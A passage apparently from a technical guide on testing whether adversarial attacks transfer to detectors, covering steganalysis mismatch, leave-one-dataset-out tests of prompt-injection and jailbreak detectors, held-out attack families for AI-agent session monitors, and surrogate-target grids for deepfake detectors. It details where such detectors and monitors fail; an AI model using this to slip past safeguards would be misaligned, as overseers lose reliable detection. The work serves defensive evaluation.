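Chaumont suggests that the best solution may be for the detector to detect a mismatch and then raise an alarm or return no decision. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías detect mismatch without labels by hiding an extra message in every image under examination and using two detectors. One separates covers from images with a message, and the other separates images with one message from images with two. If the first detector finds no message in the original, the second should find exactly one after the extra embedding. When the results contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so a rise in contradictions suggests a mismatch.

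The number of contradictions also gives a rough estimate of the error rate. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías assume that a detector guesses on images it can't handle and so gets about half of them right. If 300 of 1,000 images produce contradictions, the estimated error rate is 15%. The estimate can never exceed 50%, so it would understate an error rate like the 77% above. The method also misses images on which both detectors are consistently wrong. It requires the defender to know the hiding algorithm and the approximate message length, so it still relies on the assumption about attacks and tests only the one about harmless images.

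### Do attacks carry over better than detectors?

*Stego Battlefield* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how well hiding methods and detectors cope with new data. It tested twelve hiding methods, seven for pictures and five for text, against eight detectors. The covers came from the ALASKA#2 and DIV2K collections. The hidden material was hateful memes and harmful instructions, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly used random bits.

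The best detectors were nearly perfect on matching data. The table shows how some of them scored when the covers or the hiding method changed. F1 combines the share of stego images caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

| Detector | Training condition | Test condition | F1 when matched | F1 after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StegNet | DS on ALASKA#2 | DS on DIV2K | 0.99 | 0.03 |
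| StegNet | CLPSTNet on DIV2K | CLPSTNet on ALASKA#2 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| StegNet | RoSteALS on ALASKA#2 | RoSteALS on DIV2K | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| StegNet | StegFormer | DS | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| SiaStegNet | HiDDeN | CLPSTNet | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| XuNet | CRoSS | HiNet | 1.00 | 0.88 |

The test sets contained equal numbers of covers and stego images, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.67. An F1 of 0.03 means the detector caught at most about 3% of the stego images and passed the rest as clean. An operator would see very few alarms and might conclude there were few hidden messages.

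The losses are uneven, as the RoSteALS row shows. CRoSS alters the cover so much that detectors trained on it find it almost every time, but XuNet trained on the subtler DS method had an F1 of only 0.08 against CRoSS. A defender can't assume that a detector trained on subtle attacks will also catch crude ones.

F1 depends on the threshold, so these figures don't show whether the detectors could no longer tell stego images from covers or only needed a new threshold. If stego images still scored higher than covers but all the scores had fallen, a lower threshold would recover much of the lost F1. An evaluator who runs a similar test should also report the AUC.

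The hiding methods worked better on new covers than the detectors did. DeepMIH, the best method for hiding pictures, recovered them almost as accurately on the other collection as on the one it had trained on. Text recovery dropped more. CLPSTNet recovered 98% of messages exactly on ALASKA#2 when it had trained there, but 86% when it had trained on DIV2K. When the messages came from a new collection of harmful instructions, no method recovered more than 49% of them exactly. Sun and colleagues conclude that attacks carry over well to new data but detectors do not.

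That comparison has two weaknesses. First, Sun and colleagues count a hiding method as carrying over if the recipient can still read the message, whether or not a detector would catch it. This differs from transfer against a target model, and the two sides' scores can't be compared directly. Second, they trained each detector on a single hiding method, whereas a real defender would use every method available. The defender would have time to do this, since training a detector took at most half an hour, while training most of the picture-hiding methods took 13 to 57 hours. Sun and colleagues reply that combining detectors still requires representative examples, which the defender lacks for a method it has never seen.

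A real channel can also stop the attack. Sun and colleagues uploaded ten DeepMIH images to each of three social networks and then downloaded them. The hidden pictures survived on X and Instagram, but Facebook's compression destroyed them. An attacker who expects this can simulate the compression during training, and the resulting images will again differ from the defender's examples.

### Leaving one dataset out

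Developers of detectors for malicious prompts often pool many public datasets and then use cross-validation. Examples from each dataset then end up in both the training and test data, so the test can't show how the detector handles a source it has never seen. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the evaluator trains the detector on all the datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

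In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied both procedures to 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, which included jailbreaks, instructions hidden in documents, and ordinary questions and emails. The detectors were simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations as it processes a prompt. With Llama-3.1-8B as the language model, the AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 when each dataset was left out of training in turn, so the share of pairs in which a harmless prompt outscored a malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, the AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165. An official test set didn't reveal the problem either. The AUC on it was 0.997 because it came from the same sources as the training data.

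The likely reason is that a detector can learn to recognise the dataset instead of the attack. Eleven of the 17 datasets in the final comparison (Fomin merged two) contain only malicious or only harmless prompts. If every email from the Enron collection is harmless, anything typical of those emails predicts the label "harmless". Such cues are easy to find, since a classifier trained to identify a prompt's source dataset was right 96.6% of the time. The cues keep working in cross-validation, but they are useless or misleading on a dataset absent from training.

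Fomin's evidence for this explanation is suggestive but incomplete. For each of the 50 most heavily weighted features in one detector, he compared the weight w with the weight w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ after removing dataset i:

r = minᵢ (w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w)

A feature with r near 1 matters whichever datasets are present. A low or negative r means the feature's usefulness depends on one particular dataset. Fourteen of the 50 features fell below Fomin's cut-off of 0.5. Deleting all fourteen changed the AUC by only 0.1 points because other features made up for them, and Fomin does not claim that these features cause the gap. Datasets with both classes also had large gaps, so single-class datasets cannot be the whole explanation.

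Removing the cues is also hard. When Fomin deleted the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, the leave-one-dataset-out result got 1.75 points worse, while deleting random directions made almost no difference. Information that identifies a dataset apparently overlaps with information that identifies an attack. None of the seven standard remedies he tried improved the result by more than 0.7 points.

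The results for single datasets are more useful than the pooled AUC because they show which assumption failed. Leaving an all-harmless dataset out of training tests the assumption about harmless inputs, and leaving out an all-malicious one tests the assumption about attacks. When the Llama-based detector had not trained on the dataset being tested, it raised false alarms on 17.4% of the Enron emails but only 0.4% of the prompts in Dolly, a set of everyday questions and requests. It caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent but 42.8% of those in HarmBench.

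These figures don't carry over to other detectors. With Qwen-3.5-2B as the language model, the detector caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. An evaluator therefore has to repeat the test on the detector being evaluated and can't rely on another paper's list of "hard" datasets.

The test's accuracy depends on the collection of datasets. Fomin notes that the test will understate the loss in deployment if the datasets' creators used similar methods. If the datasets look nothing like real traffic, the test could understate or overstate the loss. The identity-check company could treat each country or phone model as a dataset, which would bring the test closer to the changes the company expects.

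Fomin also warns that a classifier with a small gap "may still be vulnerable to novel attacks designed to evade it". The held-out datasets don't include such adaptive attacks, because nobody wrote those datasets with this detector in mind.

### Leaving one attack family out

A new dataset may not contain new attacks, because two research groups can collect the same jailbreaks. The evaluator can test the assumption about future attacks more directly by removing a whole type of attack from the training data.

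King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, did this for attacks on AI agents, which are language models that can run commands and use other software. They recorded 4,047 sessions and grouped the attacks into seven families, one of which covers ways of stealing passwords and other confidential data. In each of seven rounds, they left one family out of the training data and out of any examples shown to the language models that served as detectors.

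They also removed the harmless sessions that came from the same hosts as the held-out attacks. Otherwise, a detector could give harmless sessions low scores just because it recognised the host. Someone evaluating a deepfake detector can take the same precaution by keeping each person's genuine and fake videos on the same side of the split.

The detectors could use the record of prompts, tool descriptions and messages. They could also use the list of system calls, which are the requests that programs make to the operating system. Combining the two gave the highest AUC for all ten detectors in ordinary cross-validation, but for only seven when attack families were left out. The best result, an AUC of 0.922, came from a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B that used only the system calls. A team that relied on cross-validation would have chosen the combined version of that detector, which did worse on unfamiliar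 attacks.

Even the best of these figures may be optimistic. King and colleagues based their families on a published list of security threats, and attacks from different families can still leave similar traces. One family also has only about 35 successful attacks but counts as much in the average as families with hundreds. For deepfakes, grouping fakes by the underlying generator would make sense, since two apps with different names may use the same one.

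### When the recording conditions change

A detector can also fail on familiar attacks because the recording setup has changed. King and colleagues recorded another 592 sessions with a different agent and different software around it, then tested detectors on attack families already in the detectors' training data. Three of the four detectors they compared had an AUC of at least 0.84. The fourth, TabPFN, fell to 0.66, though with a wide margin of error.

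King and colleagues traced the fall to one of its 86 measurements, the number of files used in the system's temporary folder. The original agent software always wrote files there, but 57% of the new sessions had none. This difference had nothing to do with security. Every session in the original collection had these files, so exposing the problem required a recording from a different system rather than another way of splitting the collection.

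Malware detection has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Security companies run suspicious programs in a sandbox, a closed environment that records what they do, and train detectors on the recordings. Kaya (2023), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning Methods in Realistic Adversarial Settings*, found that these detectors perform poorly on recordings from real, uncontrolled machines. The recordings differ partly because users' computers contain different malware families and software from different publishers, and partly because a program's behavior depends on its environment. Malware authors benefit from this failure without changing their code, so a test that includes only deliberate evasion would miss it.

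When researchers test deepfake detectors on material collected in the wild, all these changes occur together. The large drops in performance on *Deepfake-Eval-2024* are therefore strong evidence that at least one of the defender's assumptions is wrong, but they don't show which one.

The identity-check company can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. To test the assumption about harmless inputs, it takes genuine sessions from its own app and makes fakes from some of them with a tool whose fakes the detector was trained on. It needs new fakes because a fake inherits the noise and compression of the video it was made from, just as a stego image inherits those of its cover. To test the assumption about attacks, it makes fakes from the original training footage with a tool whose fakes were not in the training data.

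If the detector fails only on the app's sessions, the company should collect more of its own recordings. If the detector fails only on the unfamiliar tool, the company needs fakes from more generators. The company should also run a third test with the unfamiliar tool on the app's sessions, since a detector may handle either change alone but not both together.

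## Building a grid of matched and mismatched cases

To turn an attacker profile and a list of assumptions into experiments, the evaluator decides which properties of the two parties' models might differ, such as data source and architecture. The evaluator then trains a model for every combination of these properties and uses each model as both a surrogate and a target. The evaluator sorts the resulting grid of surrogate-target pairs by what the two models have in common.

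Earlier studies often tested transfer only in the matched case, between models trained on the same benchmark dataset. Inkawhich (2021) criticises this practice in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target*. Testing this way has probably made transfer look easier than it is for an attacker without the defender's data.

### The DUMB testbed

Alecci and colleagues built a grid to compare their eight cases. They chose three tasks with two classes each: bikes and motorbikes, cats and dogs, and men and women. For each task, they collected one set of images through Bing and another through Google, with 14,264 images per set on average. In each set, they removed duplicates, checked the rest by hand, and kept 5,000 images per class. They used 3,500 of these for training, 500 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

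They created four class balances by keeping all 3,500 training images of one class and 3,500, 2,334, 1,500 or 875 of the other, which gave ratios of 50/50, 40/60, 30/70 and 20/80. The test sets stayed balanced. They used three convolutional image architectures, AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG11. Two sources, four balances and three architectures make 24 models per task, or 72 in all.

The paper's abstract mentions 14 attacks, but the body describes 13. Seven are mostly optimised attacks prepared on a surrogate, including FGSM and PGD. The other six are simple edits that need no surrogate: blurring, two kinds of noise, greyscale, inverted colours, and a black square placed at random near the centre. Each attacked set contained 300 images.

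| Type of attack | Calculation | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared on a surrogate | 24 surrogates × 24 targets × 3 tasks × 7 attacks | 12,096 |
| Plain edits | 2 image sources × 24 targets × 3 tasks × 6 edits | 864 |
| Total | | 12,960 |

### How the number of pairs grows

With s sources, m architectures and b class balances, the grid has N = s · m · b models and N² ordered pairs. The order matters because an attack may transfer better from ResNet18 to VGG11 than in the other direction. The number of pairs in a case is N, the number of targets, multiplied by the number of surrogate options on each axis. An axis has one option if it must match, and s − 1, m − 1 or b − 1 if it must differ. The table shows the resulting counts for one DUMB task and one attack.

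| Case | Source | Architecture | Balance | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Same | Same | Same | 24 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 24 |
| C2 | Same | Same | Different | 24 × 1 × 1 × 3 = 72 |
| C3 | Same | Different | Same | 24 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 48 |
| C4 | Same | Different | Different | 24 × 1 × 2 × 3 = 144 |
| C5 | Different | Same | Same | 24 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 24 |
| C6 | Different | Same | Different | 24 × 1 × 1 × 3 = 72 |
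| C7 | Different | Different | Same | 24 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 48 |
| C8 | Different | Different | Different | 24 × 1 × 2 × 3 = 144 |

C4 and C8 together make up half of the 576 pairs, while C1 and C5 make up a twelfth. An average over all pairs therefore mostly reflects attackers with the wrong architecture and balance, because there are more ways to get these wrong than right. It is better to average within each case first and then decide how much weight to give each one.

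Adding one option to an axis with k options multiplies the number of models by (k + 1)/k and the number of pairs by the square of that factor. A third image source would increase the models per task from 24 to 36 and the pairs from 576 to 1,296. A fourth architecture would give 32 models and 1,024 pairs. A new axis with two options would double the models and quadruple the pairs.

The computation needed grows more slowly than the number of pairs. The evaluator trains each model once and prepares each attack once per surrogate, so the 12,096 tests required only 72 × 7 = 504 sets of attacked images. Running 300 attacked images through another target takes very little time. The evaluator can also limit the work by expanding only one side of the grid. *DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten ways of training the targets, which raised the number of these tests tenfold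 to 120,960. Varying the surrogates in the same way would have raised it a hundredfold.

A large number of tests can also give a false impression of certainty. All 12,960 results come from the same 72 models, one for each configuration. If one model happens to be unusually weak, that weakness affects every result in which it is the target.

### Results for architecture, balance and plain edits

Architecture made the largest difference. Optimised attacks worked better in C1, C2, C5 and C6, where the surrogate and target had the same architecture, and had almost no success in the other four cases. TIFGSM, which looks for a perturbation that still works if the image shifts slightly, was usually the best of them. It was the only one of the seven designed for transfer, and on men and women it succeeded almost every time in four of the eight cases.

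None of the three architectures was consistently the best surrogate. The results also did not follow the pattern suggested by earlier research, in which simpler surrogates transfer better. A grid with only one surrogate could therefore make a target look safe because the evaluator happened to choose a poor surrogate.

Whether architecture matters most may depend on the attack. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 deepfake detectors in a similar grid and tested two attacks. One attack benefited most from sharing the target's architecture, and the other from sharing its pretraining and training data.

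Alecci and colleagues report how class balance affected the TIFGSM attack on images of men and women. When the target was trained on a 20/80 split, minority-class images were easy to disguise as majority-class ones, whatever the surrogate's balance. Disguising a majority-class image as a minority-class one was extremely hard. As the target's balance approached 50/50, minority-class images became harder to disguise.

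This is a problem for detectors, because harmful examples are often the scarce ones. It also means that evaluators should report the attack's success rate separately for each class. An average would combine fakes that pass as genuine with genuine images altered to look fake, and few fraudsters want the second result.

The experiment doesn't show whether the imbalance was responsible. Discarding minority-class images also shrank the training set from 7,000 to 4,375, so the target was trained on fewer images of that class. An evaluator can separate the two effects by keeping the total size fixed and adding a control with 875 images of each class.

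Attacks also transferred better on harder tasks. The models' F1 scores on ordinary images were 0.96 to 0.99 for bikes and motorbikes, where attacks transferred poorly, and 0.82 to 0.95 for men and women, where they transferred well. With only three tasks, this is suggestive at best. Part of the difference may be ordinary error. The surrogate had classified the attacked images correctly, but the target may have misclassified some of them even without an attack.

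The plain edits won about a quarter of their comparisons with the other attacks, which is more than one might expect. Each of the six edits was compared with each of the seven other attacks in all eight cases, making 336 comparisons per task. The edit won 79 times on bikes and motorbikes, 81 times on cats and dogs, and 101 times on men and women. Most of these wins were in C3, C4, C7 and C8, where the architectures differed.

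Alecci and colleagues conclude that simple obfuscation is a solid black-box technique. The four cases where simple edits beat optimised attacks are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the optimised attacks mostly failed there and an edit could win with a low success rate. The best edit, the black square, also altered the images most. Plain edits are still a useful baseline, and they take little compute. If an optimised attack does no better than random noise of the same strength, what it learned from the surrogate isn't helping.

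### Does the dataset source matter?

The statistical test that Alecci and colleagues ran doesn't establish their conclusion that surrogate data from a different source can reduce transfer. For the cats-and-dogs and men-and-women models with a 20/80 balance, they compared the success rates of Bing-trained surrogates attacking Google-trained targets with those of attacks in the opposite direction. They used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to check whether the two sets of rates could plausibly come from the same distribution. For cats and dogs, they rejected that possibility with a p-value of 0.01.

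Every surrogate in this comparison was trained on data from a different source than its target. The test can therefore show at most that attacks are easier in one direction than the other, and it cannot measure what an attacker loses by having the wrong data. Even a difference between directions may come from the targets themselves. On the images of men and women, attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained targets did better than the reverse, but the Google-trained models were also less accurate on ordinary images.

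The result is also puzzling because the test rejects equality for cats and dogs, whose two curves Alecci and colleagues describe as almost overlapping. They describe the curves for men and women as partly separate but report no p-value for them, so they may have mixed up the two tasks. The test also assumes independent observations, but each model here contributes to many success rates.

A proper comparison keeps the target fixed and changes only the surrogate's source. For example, the target could be a Google-trained VGG11, and the two surrogates could be ResNet18 models with the same class balance, one trained on Google images and the other on Bing images. The cost to the attacker of using the wrong source is then

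Δ = ASR(Google surrogate → Google target) − ASR(Bing surrogate → Google target)

where ASR is the attack success rate. A positive Δ means that the wrong source hurt the attacker. The DUMB grid already contains 264 such comparisons for each task and surrogate-based attack, made by pairing C2 with C6, C3 with C7, and C4 with C8. Mamede and colleagues use matched differences of this kind for each axis of their grid.

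Comparing C1 with C5 in the DUMB grid doesn't isolate the effect of the data source, because C1 is the white-box case and moving to C5 also changes the attacker's access. The evaluator needs to train each configuration a second time to get a C1 surrogate that matches the target in every setting but is a separate model.

Both surrogates should also attack the same images. In the DUMB tests, each surrogate's images appear to come from the test set of its own source, so changing the source would also change the images. To test whether the images matter, the evaluator can have each surrogate attack both sets.

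*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) shows why a grid's labels need checking. In its C5, the surrogate and the target were both trained on FaceForensics++, and only the attacked images came from another dataset, Celeb-DF-V2. PGD's success rate fell from 99.6% in C1 to 65.1% in C5, compared with 89.8% when only the architecture differed. This appears to reverse the order found in DUMB, but C5 changed the images under attack, not the attacker's training data.

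Even a proper comparison of the Bing and Google models might understate the effect of source. Both search engines index the same web, and Alecci and colleagues describe removing duplicates within each dataset but not between the two. They also checked every dataset by the same rules, and acknowledge that this may have made the attacker's and defender's data more alike. A fraudster's scraped faces and a company's recorded sessions probably have much less in common than the Bing and Google images do.

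### Older networks and visible changes

Sorting cats from dogs is much easier than most detection tasks, and Alecci and colleagues call their tasks toy-like and far from real conditions. Their findings about which mismatches matter are therefore hypotheses to test on a detector, and their success rates do not carry over to it.

The three architectures all date from 2016 or earlier, and many newer image models are transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, prepared attacks on ResNet-50 and tested them on convolutional networks and transformers. The table shows the success rates of three attacks on two convolutional networks (VGG-16 and Inception-v3) and two transformers (ViT and Swin). I-FGSM applies FGSM repeatedly, MI-FGSM adds momentum to I-FGSM, and GRA is a later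 method.

| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| GRA | 84.6% | 81.9% | 46.3% | 70.9% |

A different architecture can therefore hinder an attack slightly or seriously. The choice of attack matters just as much, since GRA fooled Swin more often than MI-FGSM fooled VGG-16. A grid that uses only older attacks will make architecture mismatch look more protective than it is.

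The DUMB attacks could also change the images a great deal. Alecci and colleagues searched for the best perturbation size between 0.01 and 0.3, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues use 16/255, or about 0.06, which they describe as common practice. The only other limit in the DUMB attacks was that the original and attacked images had to have an average structural similarity of at least 0.4, where identical images score 1. The damage can be obvious at that level, and some images could score lower because the limit applied to the average. The fraudster in the running example could not use such images because a human reviewer would see them.

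If the evaluator tunes each attack on its own surrogate, two cells of the grid may differ in attack strength as well as in whether they are matched. They should either repeat the grid at one fixed strength or report the strength used for each surrogate.

Even in the C8 pairs, the surrogate and the target probably began from models pretrained on the same images, because Alecci and colleagues fine-tuned existing networks. Mamede and colleagues' results suggest that shared pretraining helps attacks transfer, so an evaluator should record it as a separate axis.

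### Grading a mismatch

An attacker often has some of the defender's data, which a grid with only "same" and "different" can't represent. In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) varied how much data the surrogate and target models shared. In the main experiments, the two models had the same architecture and shared 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of their training examples in the classes common to both. The researchers also varied how many classes the models had in common.

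To vary the overlap without changing the amount of data, Richards and colleagues trained every model on half of the original dataset. The surrogate and the target received different halves for 0% overlap and the same half for 100%. They measured the attack's success as the fall in the target's accuracy under PGD, and calculated how strongly success correlated with each kind of overlap.

| Dataset | Correlation with shared examples | Correlation with shared classes |
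|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.82 | 0.22 |

The negative values mean that attackers tended to do better with less overlap. Richards and colleagues have no firm explanation for this. Success could also peak at an intermediate level of overlap. On Mini-ImageNet, attackers who shared half the classes and 75% of the examples succeeded 35% of the time, more than in any adjacent cell. An evaluator who tests only the two extremes and interpolates between them could therefore misjudge how well attackers would do after a partial leak.

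Some of this unevenness may be due to chance. Richards and colleagues chose the shared classes and examples at random, so they ran the experiment five times and averaged the results. On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, the runs differed most when few classes were shared. With only one run per cell, as in DUMB, readers can't tell whether a bump is real or due to chance.

Testing graded overlap also takes more computation. In the DUMB grid, any surrogate can attack any target, but here each level of overlap is defined between two particular models, so Richards and colleagues trained a new pair for each cell. Five levels of class overlap and five of data overlap make 25 cells, which require 50 models. Each CIFAR-100 model took 1.25 hours to train on a graphics processor, so training took 62.5 hours for one round and 312.5 hours for five, not counting the attacks.

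Even an overlap of 0% in this study is a mild mismatch, because the attacker's examples come from the same dataset as the defender's. To vary the difference in source gradually, the evaluator can mix the two sources in different proportions while keeping the total number of examples fixed. For instance, one surrogate might train on 4,000 scraped videos, and the next on 3,000 scraped videos and 1,000 from the defender's source.

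A detector with only two classes, real and fake, doesn't allow the partial class overlap that Richards and colleagues tested. The nearest equivalent is probably partial overlap in the generators used to make the fakes. If the defender trained on fakes from eight tools, the evaluator could build surrogates whose training data covers none, four or all of those tools.

### A small grid for the identity check

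The identity-check company has one detector to protect, so it doesn't need to use every model to attack every other. In the C8 version of the example, the supplier and the fraudster differ on all three axes, so the grid needs two options for each axis.

| Axis | Same as the detector | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset source | The supplier's recorded sessions | Social-media faces and fakes from a free tool |
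| Architecture | The supplier's network | A freely available image network |
| Class balance | Four genuine faces per fake | Equal numbers |

The evaluator trains three models for each of the eight combinations, each from a different random starting point and all on the same number of videos. The three models with the detector's own settings are the targets, and all 24 models are surrogates, so each attack produces 24 × 3 = 72 surrogate-target pairs, nine for each DUMB case. In C1, three of the nine pairs are white-box tests of a model against itself, and the other six use a separately trained copy.

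Every cell starts with the same 300 fakes. They should show people who appear in neither party's training data and should pass through the app's resizing before they reach the target. Genuine faces are unnecessary here because the fraudster only wants fakes accepted. The evaluator uses two optimised attacks, one of them designed for transfer, and two simple edits, blurring and heavy recompression.

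| Tests | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised attacks | 24 surrogates × 3 targets × 2 attacks | 144 |
| Plain edits | 3 targets × 2 edits | 6 |
| Unaltered fakes | 3 targets | 3 |
| Total | | 153 |

The evaluator compares C8 with C4 to see what the right training data would add. In C4, the fraudster has the supplier's recordings but still has the wrong network and balance. The separately trained C1 pairs also allow a fair comparison with C5.

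For the variant with leaked sessions, the evaluator adds surrogates whose training data are 25, 50 or 75% supplier recordings, using only the free network and equal classes. Training each mixture three times adds nine models and 9 × 3 × 2 = 54 runs, for a total of 33 models and 207 runs. A full grid with all five source levels would need 60 models. If every model attacked itself and every other model, the two optimised attacks alone would take 7,200 runs.

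Most of these models require the supplier's data or network, so a company that bought its detector needs the supplier's help to train them. Without that help, the company can train only surrogates that use the free network and scraped faces, with either class balance (C7 and C8). If it trains three copies of each and uses every copy to test two attacks on the detector in use, it will have 12 runs. These would show how well the fraudster in the profile might do today, but not how much a leak would help.

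## Measuring how often attacks transfer

The grid's results show how the target classified every attacked fake for every surrogate-target pair. The attack success rate (ASR) summarises these classifications in one number, but researchers calculate it in several ways. In one deepfake study, the ASR of the same attack is 7% or 92%, depending on the calculation.

### What counts as a success

Suppose an evaluator attacks 100 fakes. The target missed 20 of them before any attack, so its clean error is 20%. The attack gets another 24 past the target, which is 30% of the 80 it used to catch. In total, 44 of the 100 attacked fakes now pass as genuine.

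The 30% is a conditioned ASR, because it covers only the fakes that the target got right before the attack. For a surrogate s and a target t, the formula is

ASR(s → t) = (number of fakes in C_t that t labels genuine after the attack) / (number of fakes in C_t)

where C_t is the set of fakes that t caught before the attack. Mamede and colleagues use this version, as did Neekhara, Dolhansky and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection*, an early study of transfer between deepfake detectors.

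The 44% is an unconditioned ASR, which covers all the attacked fakes. *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains* (2023) defines its transfer score this way. The relation between the two rates is

unconditioned ASR = e + (1 − e) · ASR − e · r

Here e is the clean error and r is the share of previously missed fakes that the attack accidentally causes the target to catch. The 44% assumes that r is zero. If the attack's noise led the target to catch 5 of the 20 missed fakes, the unconditioned ASR would fall to 39%, while the conditioned ASR would stay at 30%.

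An operator can use the unconditioned ASR to estimate how many attacked fakes will get through. The conditioned ASR measures what the attack itself contributes. If a detector has a clean error of 20%, an attack that changed nothing would have an unconditioned ASR of 20% and a conditioned ASR of 0%. Two detectors with the same conditioned ASR of 30% but clean errors of 5% and 40% would let through 33.5% and 58% of the attacked fakes, so the evaluator should report the clean error beside the conditioned ASR. The evaluator should also report the false-positive rate, because a detector that flagged every input would have an ASR of zero.

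Conditioning also gives each target its own test set. A weak detector that catches only crude fakes is attacked only on those, so it may have a lower ASR than a better detector that also catches borderline fakes. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon, 2023) avoided this problem by attacking only images that all 48 of its classifiers got right. Those images are probably easier than average, which may make the classifiers look more robust than they are.

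For some detectors, the evaluator must also check that the attacked input still does its job. A reworded malicious prompt may pass the detector because it is no longer malicious. A human or a program, known as the judge, has to decide this and will sometimes be wrong. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine this problem in attacks on chatbots. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

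TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where TPR and FPR are the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates. In their example, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. An evaluator who uses a judge should check its errors separately for each target and each attack.

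### Sixty detectors and 3,540 pairs

Mamede and colleagues built their grid to find out which similarities between surrogate and target help attacks transfer. They combined six backbones (the image network at the core of a detector), two kinds of pretraining and five training sets, which gave 60 detectors. Three backbones were convolutional networks and three were transformers. Pretraining used either ImageNet's general photographs or a face-recognition task. Each training set contained face swaps, reenacted faces, fully synthetic faces, edited faces, or all four types.

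Each of the 60 detectors served as the surrogate for attacks on the same 2,000 fakes, and the altered fakes were then tested on the other 59 detectors. This gives 60 × 59 = 3,540 ordered black-box pairs per attack, plus 60 white-box tests on the surrogates themselves.

AutoAttack (AA) combines several standard attacks. CW-EOT searches for a perturbation that still works, on average, after slight rotations, shifts, rescaling and added noise. Both attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range.

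Each detector had its own threshold, chosen to give the best average of its accuracy on real and fake validation images. The attacks had to aim at that threshold, so Mamede and colleagues measured an image's distance from it with the margin

m(x) = logit(p(x)) − logit(τ), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p(x) is the detector's estimated probability that x is fake, and τ is the threshold. The detector flags x if the margin is zero or more. With a threshold of 0.2, a fake that scores 0.4 has a margin of 0.98, so the detector flags it. An attack aimed at the usual threshold of 0.5 would count this fake as having already evaded detection and might stop too early.

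Many of the 60 detectors were weak. Those trained on a single type of fake had a mean AUC of 93.1 on that type, but the mean for all 60 on a mixture of types was 75.3. The 2,000 attacked fakes were also a mixture, so the targets had probably detected some of them by only a small margin. Attacks on a stronger detector might succeed less often.

### Matched contrasts

Mamede and colleagues measured the effect of each shared property with a matched contrast, which isolates that property just as comparing C4 with C8 isolates the data source. For the backbone, they grouped the pairs into strata. Within a stratum, the surrogates all have the same pretraining and training data, and so do the targets, but the two groups may differ from each other. For example, one stratum has surrogates pretrained on ImageNet and trained on face swaps, and targets pretrained on face recognition and trained on edited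 faces. With six backbones on each side, it contains 36 pairs, of which 6 share a backbone and 30 do not. The stratum's result is the difference in mean ASR between the 6 pairs and the 30.

The contrast is the average of the differences over all usable strata. There are 2 × 5 × 2 × 5 = 100 strata for the backbone. In ten of them, the surrogates and targets have identical settings, so the only same-backbone pairs are white-box tests. The study excludes these tests, which leaves 90 usable strata.

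The table shows how many percentage points each shared property added to the ASR, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.34 [18.88, 25.80] | 13.48 [9.71, 17.25] |
| Architecture family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.73 [1.70, 5.77] | 7.12 [4.35, 9.88] |
| Pretraining | 9.39 [7.58, 11.20] | 21.25 [16.42, 26.09] |
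| Training data | 3.19 [1.68, 4.70] | 19.03 [14.60, 23.46] |

The effects rank differently under the two attacks, so an evaluator who tests only one attack can't tell which mismatch protects a detector best. The pretraining result is probably the most worrying for the identity-check company, because a fraudster can download the same pretrained network the supplier used, without stealing anything, and using it helps with both attacks.

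Mamede and colleagues excluded pairs with the same backbone from the family contrast. Had those pairs been included, a third of the same-family pairs would have shared a backbone, and the AutoAttack figure would have risen from 3.7 to roughly 10 points.

In a complete grid like this one, matching pairs on the other factors makes little difference. Under CW-EOT, the mean ASR was 33% and 27% for the two groups of pairs with the same pretraining, and 6% and 12% for the two groups with different pretraining. The simple averages for same and different pretraining differ by 21 points, about the same as the matched contrast. Matching matters more when an evaluator tests a collection of public detectors, because many combinations of backbone, pretraining and data will be missing.

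### Averages and oracles

A pairwise ASR describes one surrogate and one target. To describe a target as a whole, the evaluator has to combine results from many surrogates. One way is to take the mean, which Mamede and colleagues call the source-averaged ASR. Another is to count a fake as a success if any of the attacks gets it past the target. Researchers call this an oracle because it depends on knowing which attack will work.

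Mamede and colleagues calculated two oracles. The first allows every detector except the target as a surrogate. The second, strict oracle also excludes detectors that share the target's backbone or whose training data include all of the target's training fakes. The table shows the mean over the 60 targets.

| Measure | AutoAttack | CW-EOT | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
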